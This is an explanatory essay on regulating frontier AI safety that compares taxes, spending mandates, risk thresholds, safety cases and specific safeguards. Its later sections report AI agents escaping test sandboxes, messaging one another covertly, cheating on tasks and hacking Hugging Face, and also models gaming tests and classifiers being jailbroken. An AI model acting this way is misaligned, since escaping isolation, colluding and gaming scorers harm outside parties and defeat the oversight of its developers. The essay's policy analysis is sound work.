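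The analogy is much weaker for catastrophes. If a single user can start a pandemic, the risk may not grow in proportion to use. A thief who copies a model's weights can also run it without the developer's filters, so the safeguards that inspectors saw at the developer no longer apply.

In Montero's model, the regulator can also measure x exactly. An AI inspector may be able to confirm that a filter is running without knowing whether it stops 10% or 90% of dangerous requests. Officials would need that figure to charge a developer for 1 − x, but not to require the filter. This probably makes the case for mandating AI safeguards stronger than Montero's model implies.

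Even where the analogy holds, it is unclear whether Montero's conditions for a standard are met. A filter that often refuses harmless questions may drive customers to a less careful rival, which favors a standard. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers who bear safety-related costs themselves and so will pay more for access to safer AI. If better safeguards attract such customers, they increase use, which favors a price. It also matters which developers find safeguards expensive. A developer that publishes its weights is a likely example, and it may have a great many users whom nobody can count. It would then resemble the large producer with high abatement costs, for which a standard works better.

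### Does expensive computing power make developers more careful?

Computing power is a cruder proxy than x because it doesn't measure precautions. Thresholds for computing power also become outdated, and a tax on it could increase or reduce safety, because a developer that buys less computing power has less to use for making its model powerful and for making it safe.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete for a prize. Each buys computing power and uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and Xₛ to improve safety:

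p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Performance, p, raises a developer's chance of winning. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine chances in ten of avoiding one. A disaster wipes out the prize and harms every developer. The other symbols have these meanings:

- β is how strongly performance responds to computing power. If Xₚ rises by 1%, performance rises by about β%.
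- α is how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If p rises by 1%, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about θ%.
- A and B are constants for how productive safety and performance work are.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. Putting the first equation into the second shows why. If a developer multiplies all its computing power by c and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

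c^(α − θβ).

With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Doubling all computing power then multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 1.19 if θ is 0.5 and by 0.71 if θ is 2. A tax that reduces computing power has the opposite effect. If a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster halves its computing power because of a tax, its risk rises to 11.7% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 7.3% if θ is 2.

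A regulator would therefore need to know θ to be sure that a tax on computing power helps, and there seems to be no good estimate of it for catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. But they also cite research in which a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the model grew, which suggests a weaker trade-off. That research was about chat assistants' answers, which may be a poor guide to whether a more capable system would escape control. Jensen and colleagues got their own results by solving their model numerically for many sets of values, so they describe them as robust observations rather than strict proofs.

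#### Taxing some developers and not others

A tax that exempts smaller developers works like a subsidy to them, and Jensen and colleagues find that subsidies can backfire. If θ is high, subsidizing the less productive developer is worse for safety than subsidizing the more productive one, because a close race gives both a reason to neglect safety, while a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful. In their model, a small subsidy can make disaster more likely, but a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely because its rivals can no longer compete.

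They also find no simple rule for whether to subsidize the more worried developer. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more worried one is better. If they disagree only slightly about how hard safety is, or disagree about how bad a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often better.

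### Requiring developers to spend more on safety

A tax on computing power changes how much developers buy but lets them decide how to divide it between safety and performance, while a mandate on safety spending changes that division. In the same model, suppose a developer uses 10% of its computing power for safety and the law requires 20%. If the total stays the same, safety gets twice as much and performance gets a ninth less.

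| | Risk of disaster if θ = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10% | 10% |
| Tax that halves all computing power | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| Safety share raised from 10% to 20% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

The mandate lowers the risk in both columns, so the regulator doesn't need to know which value of θ is right. If θ is 2, a developer that responded by buying more computing power would undo some of the gain, but it would have to buy about two and a half times as much to undo all of it.

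In 2023, OpenAI made a similar pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

#### What if developers respond by racing faster?

Gan (2026) studies this possibility in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three competing labs. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The other numbers are also assumptions, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting risk.

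When the law raises the safety share from 5% to 10%, the labs increase capability research from 50% of their computing power to 58.9%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 67.5%. When the law requires 25%, capability research rises to 75% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. Gan's equations imply that the chance would have fallen to about 46% if the labs had kept capability research at 50%. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

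Real labs would probably speed up less than this. Gan's labs get no income from customers during the race, and under the 25% rule they leave customers no computing power, which a lab that depended on paying customers couldn't do.

In the model, a limit on capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe far more. If all three labs must follow the research share that is best for them jointly, the chance falls to 5.8% even without extra safety spending. But they would then use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which is nearly a halt. Gan makes the same point about the White House accord, whose audits might increase safety effort but leave each lab free to develop as fast as it likes.

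The timing of safety computing matters too. In the companion paper on a single regulated lab, Gan keeps capability research at 50% and takes the extra safety computing from customers. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A share that starts above a third and declines as the model improves lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger at every later stage. A law requiring the same percentage every year would lose that extra safety.

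#### Relabeling research as safety work

Developers could also comply in name only. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that genuine safety research can make models more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may prevent accidents and also make the model easier to sell.

A developer that spends 10% on safety could therefore reach 20% by moving existing projects into the safety budget. Its accounts would show full compliance, but its risk would still be 10%. If half the increase were genuine and θ were 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster would improve by 24% instead of 46%.

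A tighter definition of safety research would help only up to a point. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with AI taxes, where a broad definition of an AI system covers activities unrelated to the harm and a narrow one makes the tax easier to avoid. Developers could count most of what they already do under a broad definition of safety research, but a narrow one might exclude useful work that officials hadn't thought of and so give developers less reason to do it.

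Relabeling is less of a problem when the law requires a particular safeguard. Whatever a developer calls its encryption project, an inspector can check whether the weights are encrypted. But the law can only require safeguards that already exist, and much of the money from a spending mandate would go toward dangers that have no safeguard yet.

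## Can a required level of AI safety be stated and tested?

A performance standard can cover dangers that have no known safeguard, but only if officials can state the result they want and check whether a developer has achieved it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have been trying to do both for decades.

### Safety targets for airplanes and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airplane designs in the United States. It requires manufacturers to make any *catastrophic* failure, meaning one that kills more than one person and usually destroys the airplane, "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this at about one chance in a billion, or less, per hour of flight. Milder failures may be more common:

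| Type of failure | Possible effect on passengers | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The figure goes back to the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in an airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an airplane had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the risk:

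10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit applies to each possible failure, not to the whole airplane. The calculation was rough, but it started from a known accident rate, which AI regulators don't have.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets safety goals for reactors by comparing them with other dangers. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal for reactor accidents is at most one in 2 million.

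Deaths are hard to predict, so engineers often use measures that are easier to calculate. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives two substitute goals for a reactor: a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a chance of a large early release of radioactive material below 1 in 100,000 a year. A hundred reactors that just met the core damage goal would together average about one core damage accident a century.

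These numbers are less strict than they look. The nuclear goals come from a policy statement, not a regulation, and the NRC later told its staff to make clear that they were "goals" and not limits. The FAA's figure is also a guideline. The FAA can refuse to approve a design that meets it on paper if experience shows that the failure can happen. Its rule also generally forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability of that failure is extremely low.

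### How engineers show that they have met a target

Before a new airplane is approved, engineers estimate its risk of serious failure without flying it for billions of hours. They list the ways its systems could fail, classify each by its worst effect, and draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to a large one. They then calculate the probability of the large failure from how often each part has failed in tests or in service.

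Suppose a catastrophe requires both a main part and its backup to fail. The main part fails once in a million flight hours, and the backup is broken without anyone noticing one thousandth of the time. The chance of losing both is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which just meets the target. Engineers can measure both of the larger probabilities, although nobody could ever measure the small one directly.

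This works only if the two failures are independent. If one fire could destroy both parts, the true risk might be far higher, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes such as fires, power losses and maintenance errors. It also concedes that data on failure rates are usually imprecise, and may accept a result up to three times the target.

An AI model can't be broken down this way. All its answers come from the same large set of weights, and engineers can't look up how often a particular weight fails. Developers also replace their models so often that experience with an old one may be a poor guide to the next. Fault trees are more useful for the safeguards around a model, such as filters and access controls. But while airplane parts fail from wear, a thief or a terrorist would deliberately look for a way past all of these safeguards at once.

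Aviation has some parts like this too, and the FAA doesn't require a probability for them. It considers pilot error rates infeasible to calculate. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts *development assurance*, a strict process for defining what the system must do and checking the design against it. Evacuations can happen in so many ways that the FAA couldn't determine the probability of failure for some cabin emergency equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Aviation has the best-known numerical target of any industry, but it also relies on process rules and mandated safeguards where it can't calculate the risk.

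### How many tests would be enough?

If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It shows how many perfect trials a developer needs to support a claim:

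| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 20 | About 60 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Less than 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. One airplane would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years to log 3 billion hours.

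Tests can therefore support a modest standard fairly easily. China requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of certain questions, and testing this takes only about 60 questions if the chatbot refuses them all. A developer could even put 3 million automated questions to a chatbot, but would also need a reliable way to grade the answers.

The harder condition to meet is that the trials must resemble real use. Suppose Northgate's filter blocks all of 3 million test requests for help with a bioweapon. This supports a failure rate below one in a million for requests *like those in the test*. A terrorist could try unusual phrasings until one works and then reuse it, so the test doesn't establish how often the filter would fail against such an attacker. Northgate also couldn't release a powerful model 3 million times to see how often it escapes human control.

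Even a correct failure rate doesn't show whether the model is safe enough. If people make 10,000 serious requests a year for help with a bioweapon, a failure rate of one in a million means about a 1% chance each year that at least one request gets an answer.

Northgate could reduce the number of trials by using two filters, much as aircraft engineers add backup systems. If each filter misses one request in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same request one time in a million, and about 3,000 trials of each filter would be enough for a rough estimate. But filters trained on similar data may tend to miss the same requests. If one filter misses a tenth of the requests that the other misses, both will miss one request in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent filters.

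### Setting a limit on risk or on capability

A *numerical risk threshold* is a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. Lawmakers could set one by copying the Concorde method. If they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a disaster of a certain size, and expected ten developers with ten dangerous scenarios each, they could divide that risk equally among the 100 scenarios and allow each a chance of one in a million a year.

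Such a number is easy to write into law but hard to check. To estimate the chance of a biological attack, Northgate would have to multiply the chances that somebody attempts one, that they use its model, that they get past the filters and that the weapon works. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81. The developer and the regulator in the earlier $100 billion example were only a factor of 20 apart.

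*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which avoid this compounding uncertainty about likelihood. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers duties. For example, Northgate might promise stronger filters and tighter security for any model that could help a biology student make a known pathogen. Testers can give students the model and see how far they get in making a harmless substitute for the pathogen, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack.

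But a capability threshold only determines when the extra duties begin, not how safe the model must be once the developer has carried them out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to reduce risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and it had no criterion for risks from *misaligned* models, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. The evaluators wanted it to state the most risk it would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. They scored a written policy, so the result doesn't show that the developer's models were more dangerous than anyone else's.

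Developers also often measure *marginal risk*, which is how much a model adds to the risk from some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines and so apply the concept inconsistently. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% without AI and 1.5% with the models already on the market, and that Northgate's new model would raise it to 1.6%. Northgate could report an increase of 0.1 percentage points over the models already on the market or 0.6 points over a world without AI. If every developer compared its model with the latest one on the market, ten releases could each add 0.1 points, which might look acceptable, and together add a full point.

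*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also points to recent work that would make capability thresholds more robust by connecting them to numerical levels of risk and to detailed scenarios. Nuclear regulators similarly use core damage as a substitute for deaths, which they can justify because engineers have modeled how one leads to the other. For AI, the link between a model passing a biology test and people being killed is much less certain.

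### Safety cases

A developer could also submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed.

Northgate's safety case might begin with the claim that releasing its model won't noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. It could support this with an *inability* argument that the model lacks the knowledge to help, citing tests in which experts failed to get useful instructions. A more capable model would need a different argument, such as a *control* argument that Northgate's safeguards would stop the model from doing serious harm even if it tried. A regulator would look for gaps in both the reasoning and the test results, and could reject the case because, for instance, the experts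 had only an hour with the model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize how AI researchers have adapted the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. Most of the work on AI safety cases deals with the moment of release, and it treats a model as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. In aviation, a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough to call an airplane safe.

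This is a serious problem for AI because, as the 3/n rule shows, a clean test record is weak evidence about rare disasters. A developer that had removed dangerous biology papers from the training data would have another reason to expect that its model couldn't help with a bioweapon. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include such decisions, along with evidence about how the company is run. They disagree with a suggestion that a company's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems, because the people in charge of a powerful model that nobody fully understands have to rely more on their own judgment.

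They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that writing a safety case harms a developer's thinking, and says the developer should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. However, they base their argument on a comparison of methods rather than data on whether companies with better safety cases have fewer accidents.

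A law could require a safety case without setting a numerical safety level, but officials would still have to decide whether the argument was good enough. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning such arguments into fixed standards, because their value comes from being tailored to the particular system. How well the regulation worked would then depend on whether the government could hire people able to find the weaknesses in Northgate's argument.

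### Requiring a mathematical proof

For some software, a developer can prove that a certain kind of failure is impossible. In *formal verification*, the developer writes the required property as a mathematical statement and proves that the program satisfies it. Another program then checks every step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input within its stated scope, so nobody has to estimate a failure rate from a sample.

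Formal verification takes so much work that it has long been limited to a few important programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The proof shows that its code behaves as specified, which rules out crashes from memory errors as long as the compiler and hardware work correctly. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs too, which should greatly reduce the labor required.

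A government could base a performance standard on such proofs. For example, it could require them for specified parts of the software that guards a model's weights and let developers write that software however they liked. An inspector wouldn't have to trust Northgate or the AI that wrote the proof, since the checker would reject an invalid step. But the inspector would have to read the statement being proved carefully, because a valid proof of the wrong property is useless, as a proof about memory errors would be if the threat were an employee handing the weights to a spy.

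Formal verification works much less well for a model's own behavior. To prove that a model never helps anyone build a bioweapon, researchers would first need a mathematical definition of "help". That is hard to write because a sentence about growing bacteria that is harmless for a student may be useful to a terrorist. Formal verification is therefore a good way to enforce a few narrow requirements on the software around a model.

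### Passing the test without being safe

Volkswagen showed that a company can meet a clear, measurable standard during official tests without meeting it in normal use. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel movement. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and much less on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating the next year.

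The limit was fine, but the official test was too predictable. AI regulators could likewise keep test questions secret, change them often and test the version that customers use. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test, so an unsafe model could pass even if its developer didn't mean to cheat.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work, including work on MCAS, to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure instead of a catastrophic one because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem.

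The one-in-a-billion target and the ban on single failures cover only catastrophic failures, so under that classification Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting possible failures and how quickly pilots would respond to them, and the 2024 guidance reflects this.

Capability thresholds are open to the same mistake. If Northgate decides for itself that its model can't give dangerous help with biology, its strictest safeguards never take effect. Regulators will find it hard to avoid delegating when the company's engineers know the system best, but they can at least check the judgments that determine which rules apply.

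### Which kind of standard fits AI?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, base the choice among the three kinds of standard on how cheaply officials can measure the result, or a good proxy for it, and on how alike the firms are. Firms count as alike only if most of them work in similar ways and their technology is fairly stable.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
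|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Performance standard or mandated safeguard | Performance standard |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Mandated safeguard | Management-based standard |

If officials can measure the result they want, they can let each firm find the cheapest way to reach it. If they can't measure it but the firms are alike, officials can study the industry once and require every firm to use the method that works. When neither approach is possible, the firms know far more than the government does, so it makes sense to require them to find their own risks and plan for them.

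Food safety is one example. US inspectors used to look at and smell meat, which reveals little about microbes. Since 1996, meat and poultry plants have had to identify the points in production where contamination can occur, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records. Plants don't need advance approval for their plans, but officials can inspect the records and take samples.

Coglianese and Lazer also explain when requiring a plan is enough. Suppose planning costs a firm $150,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save $1 million. The expected saving is only $100,000, so the firm won't plan voluntarily. If the law forces it to plan and it finds the saving, it will make the change without further orders. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals takes this approach, requiring firms to make plans but not to carry them out. Catastrophic risk is different, because a safeguard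 that mostly protects other people may cost the developer far more than it gains. A developer would often have reason not to carry out such a plan unless the law also punished it for failing to do so.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this approach to AI and favor management-based standards. They consider uniform design rules and performance tests unrealistic for AI as a whole because AI systems vary widely in design and use, and both keep changing. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which works only if officials know where the road goes, and a management-based standard to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom but needs a person holding the other end.

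They allow exceptions. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same performance test as any other brakes, and a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline information when somebody asks how to harm themselves. But they would still want the developer to have a system for finding dangers the rules don't mention.

Their argument covers AI uses from movie recommendations to self-driving cars, but it is weaker for the few companies that train the most capable models. Those companies are more alike than AI firms in general because they use similar methods and chips, though their technology changes quickly. The rule may therefore favor different kinds of regulation for different dangers at the same company. Methods for protecting model weights from theft change more slowly than the models, which favors mandated safeguards. A management-based standard fits loss of control better, because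 that danger is hard to measure and new models may fail in new ways.

There is some evidence that management-based standards work. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the new food safety rules. But people get sick from food every year, so a food producer and its inspectors can learn whether its plan is working. An AI developer may not learn that its plan for preventing a catastrophe is useless until the catastrophe happens.

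Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, are more cautious, arguing that such strategies deserve more attention but doubting that the results will be large or reliable enough for them to be the main way of protecting the environment. Coglianese and Crum also acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", producing the required plans and analyses without taking them seriously, and conclude that some form of auditing is necessary. But auditors would face the same difficulty in measuring risk. They can check whether Northgate held its monthly safety meeting much more easily than they can tell whether the meeting made its model safer.

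## Which AI safeguards are known well enough to require?

Before requiring a safeguard, lawmakers need to know whether an inspector can check that it is in place, what evidence shows that it lowers risk, what it costs, and what it would miss. Five candidates are security for model weights, safeguards against biological misuse, screening of DNA orders, independent testing before release, and isolation of AI systems under test. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can show that any of the five has prevented one. The evidence comes from experiments, simulated attacks and, for isolation, recent escapes by AI systems.

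### Security for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
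| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An inspector can check for much of what RAND recommends, such as keeping the weights on a few guarded machines, giving few people access, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. If Northgate's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in under half an hour. At 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, and the security team might notice. The limit has to leave enough bandwidth for the model's answers, but text needs very little.

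Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. It didn't promise that these controls would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, so its standard fell short of RAND's top levels. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator control over part of its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents were trying to get better test scores, but an intruder with the same access might have looked for model weights. OpenAI then moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage, removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. In 2024, RAND had recommended keeping few copies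 of weights and storing them in guarded places.

Strong security can slow a developer down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Security also doesn't stop customers from misusing a model, and it makes no sense for a developer that publishes its weights. Lawmakers would have to exempt such developers or ban publication, and may not want to do either. For other developers, the basic measures are familiar and visible enough to require now.

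### Safeguards against biological misuse

The main safeguard here is a *classifier*, a smaller AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In January 2025, Anthropic published a test of its classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computing use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A version that Anthropic described a year later added only about 1% to computing costs, so cost is no longer much of an objection to requiring classifiers.

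The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards of this kind by measuring how long experts need to get past them. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and its experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they attacked. But they needed more time as safeguards against biological misuse improved, from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

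A law could turn this measure into a performance standard. For example, it might require that experts with specified skills fail to get dangerous help within 40 hours, and an inspector could check this. But 40 hours isn't long for a group willing to spend months.

It is also unclear how much the blocked answers would have helped anyone. Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without safeguards scored 63%. But the trial didn't test whether people could carry out their plans. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a laboratory trial with 153 novices. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without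 it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may well be more useful.

Classifiers protect only models that stay on the developer's servers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. The best downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. In cyber tests in 2026, AISI found the gap narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured the year before, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If biology is similar, a classifier requirement may provide less than a year of protection before somebody releases an equally capable model for download.

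Removing dangerous material from the training data would last longer, because the model never learns it. In August 2025, researchers at AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI reported that small models trained this way resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the missing biology, with little loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method looks promising, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so it would be too early to require it of every frontier developer.

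### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with a plan for an engineered virus usually still needs to obtain the DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening helps no matter which AI model the customer used, including one with published weights.

A regulator could measure compliance with screening requirements directly and cheaply by placing test orders. In 2024, researchers at MIT placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 companies filled them.

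Screening software needs updating as AI improves. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that several screening programs missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After the suppliers updated their software, the programs flagged about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Free screening software exists, so the main cost is staff time spent on suspicious orders and unfamiliar customers. An industry group estimates that its members, who screen voluntarily, have about 80% of the world's capacity, which suggests that companies can afford to screen. Competitors can still offer faster service by skipping the checks, and a legal requirement would remove that advantage.

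Screening would miss orders placed in countries without such a law, DNA made on a laboratory's own machine, and pathogens obtained in some other way. It would also do nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control. But of the five candidates, it does best on the first three questions, even though the companies that would have to comply don't develop AI models.

### Independent testing before release

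Testing makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. An inspector can easily confirm that a test took place, but the test's value depends on what the tester was allowed to see.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A law that required only a test score might not give evaluators that sort of access. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

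Independent tests of OpenAI's Astra models informed the public and presumably the developer, but they didn't decide whether a model was released. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards and couldn't rule out that the model reached this level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it that month with a Critical rating. A testing requirement without a rule for acting on the results wouldn't decide whether a model is released either.

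Running such a test can be cheap. The typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), so AISI's 12 attempts would have cost roughly $2,000. Building the test took five months, and the model passed it on its first try. Most of the expense is skilled labor, which testers need again whenever the test becomes too easy for new models.

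Testing before release has the usual limits of a clean test record, and it also misses any model the developer never intends to release. One such model caused most of the damage in the worst known AI security incident of 2026.

### Isolating systems under test

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers switch off some of its safeguards and give it tools. The test itself could cause harm if the model reached the internet or the developer's other systems, so they run it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to prevent that.

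#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to contact one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

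Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it had no check for this.

OpenAI reports that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. By 13 July they had run commands on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to find out whether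 its own data was affected. It linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about agents inside its own infrastructure.

There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes and had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the software service, so they shut it down and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

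The outside investigators can't confirm this account of the safeguards. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter post with the same title, says that scope didn't include the effectiveness of safeguards. So OpenAI is the main source on its own failures, and California is now suing it over them.

#### Requirements that would have covered it

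| What failed | Requirement that would have covered it | Could lawmakers have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes had an indirect route to the internet | No route out, direct or indirect, while a model's safeguards are off | Yes, since separating dangerous systems is old security practice |
| Agents in different sandboxes could exchange messages | No service or storage that separate test runs can both alter | Perhaps, though few people expected agents to cooperate like this |
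| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | Stop the run when an agent breaks out of its limits, and tell senior managers | Yes |
| Nobody noticed the attack as it happened | Live review of agents' actions by a separate system | Yes in outline, but with little evidence on how well it would work |

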